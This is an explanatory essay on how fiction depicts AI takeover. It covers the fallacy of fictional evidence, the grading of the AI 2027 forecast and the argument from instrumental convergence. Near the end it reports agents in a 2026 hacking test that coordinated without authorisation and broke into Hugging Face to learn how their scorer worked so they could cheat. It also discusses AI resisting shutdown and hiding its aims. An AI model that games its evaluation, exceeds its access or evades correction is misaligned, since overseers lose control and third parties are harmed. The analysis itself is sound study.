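# How fiction depicts AI takeover and machine warfare, and the real questions it raises

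## The stories, their history and the terms needed

In Arthur C. Clarke's 1964 short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into one network. One day in 1975 every telephone on Earth rings at once. Engineers work out that the network has become a mind, and it soon begins to interfere with military systems. They decide to switch the satellites off, but the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground.

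This is a story of AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of the world's decisions against the will of the people who held it. The plot is about a century older than Clarke's version, and its machinery has changed from steam engines to language models, but the outline has stayed much the same. People build a machine for their own purposes, it acquires abilities or aims they did not intend, and by the time they want to stop it they can't. Writers differ more on practical details, such as whether the machine has rivals, who or what fights for it, and where it gets electricity and spare parts. Some of these details bear on real AI and some are there because the plot needs them, and it is often hard to tell which from the story alone. An off switch that no longer works, for example, is both good drama and a real engineering problem. So each element raises the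 questions of what it clarifies about real systems and what it distorts.

### The plot since 1863

Samuel Butler was a young Englishman working in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, already contains most of the argument about machine takeover. Machines had gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, far faster than any animal had ever developed. People were giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day, and Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected no battle, because machines would need people to feed them, mend them and produce their young, and so would treat people rather well, as people treat horses and dogs. He still ended the letter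 by calling for the destruction of every machine of every sort, and added that if this was no longer possible, our servitude had already begun.

It is hard to say how far Butler was joking (he also looks forward to courtship between steam engines), and he did not settle on one view. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces his thinking from there to a second letter of 1865, which treats machines as extensions of the human body, and then to the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines have become something like parasites that live on their makers' love of material comfort. Throughout, he had the factory in mind. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had written with awe in 1844 about "machines making machines" in Manchester, and Butler combined that idea with natural selection. Others did the same at about the same time. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall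 described to a Cambridge debating society a machine with a brain of wheels and bands. It learned by association and made slightly varying copies of itself, so that the ones best at finding fuel would last longest.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt against their manufacturers, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are biochemical and look human, and each does the work of two and a half men. Čapek's concerns were more immediate than Butler's. According to Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had appalled him, and the play also criticizes the efficiency movement, which valued people by their output. Čapek complained in the *Saturday Review* that what people had invented had "escaped the control of human hands". But when G. B. Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed the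 play in London, he thought the critics had made too much of the robots. He replied that he was "much more interested in men", according to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R.*, so the play should not be read as a failed forecast about robots.

Artificial brains in the American pulp magazines tended to go mad and turn on their creators, according to *Computers*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. But John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) is a friendlier story, and it contains an idea that has lasted. Its machines design a more intelligent machine to fight off an invasion from another solar system, and that machine designs a better one, and so on.

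Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, applied Butler's idea to digital computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester, Turing (1951) supposed that machines could think and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He concluded that people should eventually expect "the machines to take control", as Butler had imagined in *Erewhon*. The remark is famous, but the argument for it is very short. Turing doesn't explain how more intelligent machines would gain control, and he leaves out Butler's reason for hoping they would treat people kindly, which was that they would need people to feed and repair them.

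Over the next decade, novelists gained a real machine to write about. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US government turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a system that could monitor all North American airspace. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. IBM, which built the hardware, says the computer system at each centre weighed 250 tons and took up an acre of floor space. According to the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*, the first centre went into operation in 1958, and by 1963 there were 27, connected by 25,000 telephone lines. SAGE combined radar reports into one picture of the air battle and calculated how best to use missiles and aircraft against an attack, while commanders watched the picture and gave the orders.

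In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, a naval commander in the Second World War, a defence computer uses its control of the nuclear weapons to subjugate humankind, according to Hachette Australia's page on the book. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge and kill nearly everyone. The real scares of the period involved errors rather than computers with hostile aims. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, says that malfunctions and human errors at NORAD, the North American air defence command, almost set off a nuclear war on numerous occasions. A Tech Monitor review of a book by the historian Paul Edwards says the world came within four minutes of war in 1979. Both claims are strongly worded. In the 1979 case, a training scenario had got into the live warning system, and officers who checked the early-warning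 sensors found no missiles. The film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager starts what he takes for a game with NORAD's computer, is much closer to this incident than *Colossus* is.

SAGE stayed in service until January 1984, the year of *The Terminator*, whose defence computer tries to exterminate humanity, and of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Writers who had learned about computers from the giant machines of the 1940s mostly pictured the takeover computer as a building, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that few of them foresaw the microprocessor. A striking exception is Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", from 1946, in which every home has a screen and keyboard on a shared network, and one unit starts acting on its own initiative. By the early 1980s home computers, networks and hackers were familiar, and *Neuromancer* began a trend for stories about sentient software.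 This changes the plot considerably, because people can bomb a building or cut its power, at least in principle, whereas software can run in many places at once, possibly without anyone knowing where they all are.

Novelists in the same decades took up Campbell's chain of machines that design better machines. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing's, had seriously argued for the idea in 1965 and named it the "intelligence explosion". Novelists found it easier to believe as chips grew steadily cheaper. The chain leads to a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It also gives the machine a definite goal, which is to acquire compute, the computing hardware available to an AI, measured by the operations it can perform. An extreme case is the Matrioshka brain in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a set of nested shells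 around a star that do nothing except process data.

Since 2021, people who work on AI have been writing such stories as forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a year-by-year history of the five years to come, and it stops short of a takeover. *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, has two endings, one of which is a takeover. Works like these are scenarios, which are forecasts in the form of a story that their authors claim could happen roughly as told. The technology behind them is the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and that had kept improving as companies gave it more data and compute. By 2025 there was also a more specific worry, because the leading AI companies were openly trying to have AI do AI research, as in Campbell's chain.

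### Takeover, extinction, misuse and war

A takeover need not kill anyone. Butler's machines keep people in comfort, and Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976) presents a secret computer takeover as not necessarily bad. Takeover and extinction are separate events, though they often occur together. The standard early example is S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), where machines take over one human activity after another and finally eliminate the species. Extinction can also happen without a machine takeover. In "The Last Evolution", invaders kill the last humans, and the machines, which had lived peacefully alongside people, inherit the Earth.

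The definition includes the words "against the will of the people who held it", which are hard to apply to Butler's letter because he complains that people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. If everyone is content to let machines decide and could still take the decisions back, then people have delegated control, however unwisely, and there has been no takeover. It becomes a takeover when they want control back and cannot get it. Since nobody may try for years, a society could pass that point without noticing, which is perhaps the most uncomfortable implication of Butler's letter.

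People's misuse of computers to hold power can look much like an AI takeover to those they rule. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a well-meaning technocratic elite uses computers to run a repressive society. It may make little practical difference to a citizen whether a person or a program has decided his future. The distinction matters for the remedy, because an elite can lose an election or a revolution, and the computers will then serve whoever comes next. A rough test is to ask whose decision stands when the machine and the people in charge conflict. The answer is not always clear. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a small class of technocrats holds all the meaningful jobs, yet on Franklin's reading their central computer has the real political power.

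War fought with AI under human command can be as destructive as any takeover, even if human institutions never lose control. The closest famous example, though an imperfect one, is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). An American bomber that can't be recalled because its equipment is damaged sets off an automatic Soviet doomsday weapon, and civilization ends. Nobody can overrule the weapon by then, so in a narrow sense a machine makes the last decision. But the weapon has no aims and governs nothing afterward; it carries out a threat that a government chose to make. Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) starts with the same kind of war, but humans then lose control. Western forces build killer robots to reverse a war they are losing, and the robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, then start designing their own successors.

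### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Some of what these machines do is no longer fictional. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. METR, an organisation that measures such agents, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that the strongest one it had tested completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though METR distrusts its own figures above that length. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents can therefore break into computers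 outside their test and coordinate without permission. But these agents ran on hardware that people owned and powered, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, a week after the attack began.

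## What a story can and cannot show about the future

### The case against stories as evidence

In conversations about advanced AI, someone usually brings up a film. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that superintelligence could be catastrophic, heard about *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* so often that he named the mistake of treating such stories as evidence "generalization from fictional evidence". In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the name to a talk he gave in 2003 and define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected to write fiction.

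In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people treat the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as if the nuclear war in them had happened on another planet much like Earth, and then ask whether history will repeat itself. They do this even though they don't believe the films are real. As he points out, nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war. He once made a similar mistake himself. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced hardware but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating a fictional character as a real case. One can fairly say only that Vinge chose to write him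 that way, which is weak evidence of what Vinge expected, and no evidence if he did it for the plot.

A story also assumes a great deal before any argument starts. A forecaster can put 30% on one outcome and 20% on another, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Yudkowsky counts the cost in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures, it takes 98 bits of evidence to cut the field to four, and only two more to single out the film. Nearly all the work goes into getting it onto the shortlist. Someone who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, yes or no, has skipped that work. (Nobody knows how to count possible futures, but the point doesn't depend on the figure of 100.)

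In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom describes a related problem he calls good-story bias, the tendency to judge a future likely because it makes a good plot. If our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, futures that make good stories will feel familiar, and we should suspect that we overestimate their likelihood. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction might be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

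Correcting for this bias doesn't necessarily make the future look safer. If someone puts the chance of a robot war at 5% and of some duller catastrophe at 1%, then on reflection changes these to 3% and 6%, the total rises from 6% to 9%. Bostrom thinks the total might well rise. But he supposes the bias exists and doesn't measure it, and he concedes that the data on how people misjudge risks are ambiguous. Dullness also doesn't make a catastrophe likely, since most of the dull catastrophes people could invent will never happen.

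### What a plot needs

Readers can correct for the bias in plots more easily if they know its direction. Takeover stories usually need a villain the audience can see or hear, a contest that lasts, a human who can win it, and an inventor.

Stories need a villain, so they give the machine a voice, a face or at least a red light. Real AI systems are software on racks of servers, and one with dangerous aims could look exactly like one that works properly. Films also need the war to last, so the two sides must be fairly evenly matched. Yudkowsky notes that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, whereas a superintelligence might win almost at once. A transfer of control to machines over many decades, as in Butler's letter of 1863, is just as hard to film as a sudden victory, because it has no climax. Films therefore tend to show takeovers that are neither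 very fast nor very slow.

For a human to defeat the machine, the story has to give it a weakness. In *WarGames*, a teenager gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. A real system might not have such a weakness, and even if it did, people might not find it in time. Some stories also give the machine a single inventor, such as Charles Forbin in *Colossus* or Miles Dyson in *Terminator 2*, where the heroes can destroy Dyson's work in one night. In reality, several companies with thousands of employees are building similar systems at the same time, so persuading one person or destroying one laboratory would not stop the work.

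All four of these conventions make a takeover easier to notice and stop than it might really be, so a reader who discounts them may end up more worried. But fiction also depicts takeover far more often than its real probability could justify, whatever that is, because a story in which the AI works well and no one is harmed has little drama. We therefore can't learn the probability by counting novels.

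### What a story can do

A story is a decent answer to someone who can't imagine how something could happen, because it gives him one path and he can check each step. It can be more convincing than it should be, since a path that reads smoothly may still contain an impossible step. Authors can also make steps unrealistically easy, for example by having the guards look away or making the password easy to guess. But if every step holds up when checked, it is wrong to say that no path exists.

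Stories are perhaps better at exposing assumptions that people didn't know they were making. Many people assume that machines would have to hate us to rule us. Butler's machines feed and house people well because they need their labour, and readers who meet them can see the assumption whether or not they agree with Butler about steam engines. An argument could also expose it, but people tend not to notice this sort of assumption until they see a counterexample.

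Yudkowsky's last complaint partly supports this use of fiction. He thinks the worst effect of other people's stories is that they stop us from using our own imaginations, because we recall the stories instead of thinking for ourselves. That is a good reason not to borrow *The Terminator*, but also to want more stories with different machines and different endings, so that no single one comes to mind every time.

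Writing a serious claim as a story gives people an excuse to dismiss it as fiction. H. G. Wells noticed this early, complaining in "The Extinction of Man" (1897) that if a story-writer put a sober probability into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it utterly impossible. Good-story bias has the opposite effect, making dramatic futures feel likely, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

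The third use is to make a vague claim specific enough to dispute. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could. They also planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even if the particular result is unlikely. At least one critic who thought the scenario was way off wrote a reply, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. The statement that AI may have large effects in the coming decades would be unlikely to draw such a reply.

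### The arithmetic of a detailed plot

Simple arithmetic illustrates Lifland's trade-off. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole plot is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Readers can easily forget that a plot made of likely steps can be unlikely overall, because each new detail makes the story more vivid as well as less probable.

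The kind of event a story ends in can be much more likely than the story's plot, because the event could also come about in other ways. Suppose there are five independent routes to it, each with a 10% chance. The probability that all five fail is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, about 59%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 41%. Refuting one story's plot therefore does little to show that the event won't happen.

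The 41% figure depends on the routes being independent, which real routes to a takeover are unlikely to be. One plot may rely on hacking, another on bribery and a third on robot factories, but all of them may need an AI with aims that its makers didn't intend. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an AI, and each route has a 50% chance of success with one and no chance without one. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>), or about 19%. If the five routes always succeed or fail together, it is only 10%. The chance can also be higher than 41%. If the first route to succeed always closes off the others, the five chances add up to 50%.

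Dependence affects the ten steps too. The 80% has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, but people tend to estimate it as things stand today. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research should doubt it less if AI has already automated programming. Multiplying ten estimates made from today's standpoint will therefore often give too low a number. A sceptic can also lower the result by dividing the plot into more steps, and an enthusiast can raise it by thinking of more routes, so these calculations are better for finding shared assumptions than for producing a trustworthy probability.

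### *AI 2027* as a forecast

Getting the future wrong is a failure for a scenario that claims events could happen roughly as told, but not for a novel. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, states predictive accuracy as its goal, though it doesn't claim that its story is more likely than not. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

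Part of its authority came from Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo got it all right, then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than in mid-2024 as predicted, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda failed to appear. That is still an impressive record for a scenario written in 2021. But people remember it because it did well, and nobody has counted the forgotten scenarios from the same year.

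For *AI 2027* there is a proper grading, though the authors did it themselves. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. For each quantity the authors estimated a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the story and 50% half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. Some individual results were these:

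| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The needs of the plot may have influenced the forecast in the last row, though outsiders cannot know whether they did. The scenario follows one fictional company, OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real one. A clear leader makes the story much easier to tell, but the real race turned out closer.

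The overall percentage depends a good deal on the method of averaging. The authors averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen concern compute, and the authors didn't want compute to dominate, which seems reasonable. One of their main indicators, the length of programming task that AI can complete, is more awkward. Progress ran at 104% of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the line they had put on their graph, which contained an error.

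The grade measures the speed of events, so it can be used to adjust the dates of the story's main event, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start of 2027 to late 2027. The same division moves the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The scenario's revised dates, which also allow for slower growth in compute and staff, are mid-2028 to mid-2030. All these dates assume that the scenario has the order of events right and only their timing wrong.

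Few of the 2025 predictions tested that assumption. Most of the qualitative ones came out on pace, but the forecasters admit that at least one, a description of how companies train their models, was already true when they published it. Nothing resembling a takeover was due in 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the grading pointed out that claims about alignment (whether an AI has the aims its makers intended) can't be graded this way until something goes wrong.

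The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres, while the grade for the quantity that matters most, how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that this grade was low mainly because they had since revised their estimate of the initial speed-up. They had published the scenario before an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The reply explains the low grade, but it also means that the scenario started from a wrong estimate of its most important quantity. The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian. In the same report, Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management,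 makes the more useful objection that the inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society.

No one seems to have repeated the full grading since October 2026, but one quantity has been compared more recently. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier they had put the chance of such a speed-up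 by November at under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

That is a remarkable change for a scenario that had been running at 65%. The estimate deserves some caution because it covers one company, and METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in its favour, and about nine minutes at Google. By that standard, the original *AI 2027* curve is more than a hundred times too high. The comparison is a little unfair, because the curve describes benchmark-style tasks and, as Naam acknowledges, *AI 2027* had warned that real work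 might be much harder. But the gap matters because the story is about AI that does real research.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. The dates forecast by Lifland and colleagues moved later during 2025, then began moving earlier in the spring of 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Swings of this size suggest that nobody should rely heavily on the exact year. Forecasts that aren't written as stories haven't done better, however. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many of them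 with 18 months of actual progress and found that most, including Todd's own, had predicted slower progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who predicted the slowest progress. So writing a forecast as a story doesn't seem to have badly hurt its accuracy on near-term trends, though there is no evidence yet on whether those trends end in a takeover.

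### Three questions to put to any depiction

The arithmetic and the grading suggest three questions to ask of both novels and scenarios. Which premise does the outcome most depend on? Would the outcome still follow without the events that merely serve the plot? What observation would count as evidence against it?

Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" assumes that a large enough telephone network becomes a mind, and everything frightening in the story follows from that premise. The main plot convenience is that the satellites stop responding to commands just when the engineers decide to switch them off. Without it, the story would end in a minor nuisance. People have since connected billions of devices, and no mind has emerged from the connections alone, which is strong evidence against the premise. But a machine that resists being switched off could come about in ways that have nothing to do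 with telephones.

*AI 2027* assumes that AI which can do AI research will speed up that research enormously. If companies hand most of their research to AI and progress hardly accelerates, that assumption is wrong, and changing the story's dates won't fix it. The single leading company is there at least partly to simplify the story, and whether a takeover would still follow with several equal competitors is a serious question. The takeover ending is harder to test because it involves an AI that hides its aims until it is too strong to stop. Years without an incident would look much the same whether or not such an AI existed, so the evidence would have to come from looking inside the systems or catching one hiding its aims.

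## Why fictional machines turn on people, and why real ones might

Writers of takeover plots have to explain why the machine would want control, and most choose one of four motives: the machine hates people, it is defending itself, it carries out an order too literally, or it is busy with something else and people are in the way. The choice matters outside fiction because each motive calls for a different precaution. Engineers could guard against hatred by not building machines with anything like emotions, but a machine without emotions is just as dangerous if the problem is a badly chosen order.

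### Four motives

The clearest case of hatred is AM, the merged war computer in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which has kept the last five people on Earth alive for 109 years in order to torture them. AM hates people because they built it able to think but unable to go anywhere or make anything of its own. The story is horrifying, but it is a poor model of any real system. Nobody has much reason to build a machine that wants revenge, and hatred isn't useful enough for a machine to adopt it as a means to another goal. The story also flatters people a little by imagining that a computer running through the whole planet would devote itself to five of them.

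Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator*, attacks people because it sees them as a threat. This is a more ordinary motive than AM's, and people could in principle address it. A machine that fights only in self-defence has no reason to fight people who can't or won't harm it.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They apply the last part so strictly that they ban driving and take away sharp tools. They also treat unhappiness as a harm, so they give drugs or brain surgery to anyone who remains unhappy. When their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the central computer that runs them, they stop him and operate on his brain, and he wakes up content. This is a takeover, since people want their lives back and can't have them. But the fault is in the directive, which leaves out freedom,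 so more reliable humanoids would only have enforced it better.

In a public question-and-answer session in 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known illustration of how AI could harm people through indifference. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but any ants living in the area to be flooded will drown. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position. Screenwriters seldom use this motive, probably because a villain who barely notices the hero is hard to write. The comparison assumes a machine that is already far more powerful than people and already has a project as large as a dam. It also leaves out the fact that people, unlike the ants, design the thing that might harm them.

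The motives overlap. Williamson's humanoids defend themselves against Sledge, though they don't seem to value their own existence. They have to keep running to guard people.

### The argument for instrumental convergence

A machine can therefore have a reason to protect itself without any survival instinct. This is a special case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the case for it in 2008, and Bostrom later gave it its name. As an argument about takeover, it has four premises:

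1. The AI has goals that last long enough for it to plan ahead.
2. Resources and continued operation help with most such goals.
3. People threaten the AI's operation or compete with it for resources.
4. The AI is able to do something about this.

If all four premises are true, the AI has both a reason to take control from people and some chance of succeeding, whether its makers wanted it to cure diseases or to sell shoes. It doesn't have to hate people or be conscious for the argument to hold. But each premise faces a serious objection.

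The usual objection to the idea that AIs will have lasting goals is that a language model answers a question and then stops, and isn't waiting for anything between conversations. Its behaviour may look purposeful, but one can also describe a thermostat as wanting a warm room, so the description proves little. This objection was stronger a few years ago. Companies now sell agents that work on one task for hours, and these agents must keep track of their aim to be useful. But this only shows that an AI can have goals that last as long as its task. An AI that wants to finish a report by Friday has little use for power after that. Nobody knows how readily training for longer and longer tasks will produce aims that outlast them, and this is perhaps the weakest point in the argument.

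The claim that resources and survival help with most goals depends on how one counts goals. Suppose an AI could end up in any of ten final states, and in one of them it is switched off. If each state is equally likely to be the one it prefers, it has a reason to avoid being switched off in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in 2021, for ideal decision-makers in environments with certain symmetries. But nobody picks an AI's goals at random, and Turner has since warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do. Even when something is useful, the risk or wrongdoing involved in getting it can be a reason not to pursue it. Money would help with most people's goals, yet few people rob banks, partly because they expect to get caught and partly because they think it is wrong.

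Defenders of the premise can reply that the way developers choose goals is not reassuring, because they train AI on difficult, open-ended tasks, where extra money, computers and time help most. Like people who don't rob banks, an AI might refrain because it thinks theft is wrong, but only if its makers succeeded in giving it that belief. The premise seems right that an AI would face pressure to gain resources, but whether it gives in depends on what else it cares about and what it expects to get away with.

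The main objection to the third premise is Butler's point that machines would need people. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a machine in that position would do better to trade than to fight. But this need may not last, and while it does, a machine could keep people alive and working and still take away their control. People are also a threat mainly to an AI with harmful aims, because they would shut it down or retrain it if they discovered those aims, whereas they will happily leave a useful AI with good aims running.

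The objection to the last premise is that one AI system, running on hardware that other people own and monitor, would face eight billion people with armies and police. That is a good reason not to expect a takeover by today's systems, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because an AI that expected to lose would have a reason to behave well until it expected to win. This possibility makes the argument hard to refute, as with the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, and critics reasonably dislike that.

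### The dispute over *The Terminator*

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about whether *The Terminator*, the most famous film on the subject, helps them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the issue, thinks it makes people worry about the wrong thing. In *Life 3.0* (2017) he lists the fears that AI will turn evil or become conscious as common myths, and says the real worry is a competent machine whose goals differ from ours. In 2022 a blogger who writes as skluug answered such complaints in an essay called *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*.

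The films' dialogue mostly supports the blogger on motive. In the 1984 film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that the defence network "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet had just become self-aware after learning at an accelerating rate, and that its operators had panicked and tried to pull the plug. Skynet then fired its missiles at Russia because it knew the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home. Skynet doesn't say it hates anyone. It attacked people because they were about to stop it from doing its job, which is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence.

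But most viewers remember a metal skeleton with red eyes, which is hard to see as anything but malicious. Tegmark is also right about self-awareness, at least as *Terminator 2* presents it, as the moment when a safe machine becomes dangerous. The argument from instrumental convergence only requires that the AI can predict that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. A system could make that prediction without any inner life, and might do so a little more reliably with each new version, so there need not be a single moment when it becomes dangerous.

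The films also get the strategy wrong. Skynet alarms its operators before it has made itself safe from them, and it responds by starting a nuclear war that would wreck power stations and factories it might need. A more capable machine with the same motive would try not to give anyone a reason to shut it down. So the films explain fairly well why an AI might turn on people, but they give viewers the wrong idea of what they would see first.

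### The break-in at Hugging Face

If instrumental convergence is a real tendency, weaker versions of it should appear in systems that are far from able to take over anything. The best-documented candidate is the July 2026 hacking test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. The records include the agents' chains of thought, which are working notes they write before acting. Claims about what these agents wanted or believed are based on those notes and the actions that followed.

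About 700 of the 1,200 or so agents that had made contact with one another took part in the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. (The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets have no solution of the required kind.) The agents therefore looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

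To study motives more closely, the investigators used AI tools to label the reasons in the notes of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
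| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough, because nobody had time to check the labels carefully and an agent might want old records to learn about the scorer. They still support the broader conclusion that the agents were trying more to understand how the test was scored than to steal its answers.

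Of the four motives in fiction, indifference fits best. The agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face, which had something they thought they needed. METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended or out of scope, but very few stopped for that reason. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued with the rest. Williamson's kind of motive fits badly, even though these agents were also trying to complete an assignment. His humanoids follow their instructions to the letter, whereas these agents had instructions to use one particular method and didn't claim to have misunderstood them. They wanted a passing score even where they couldn't get one by doing the task.

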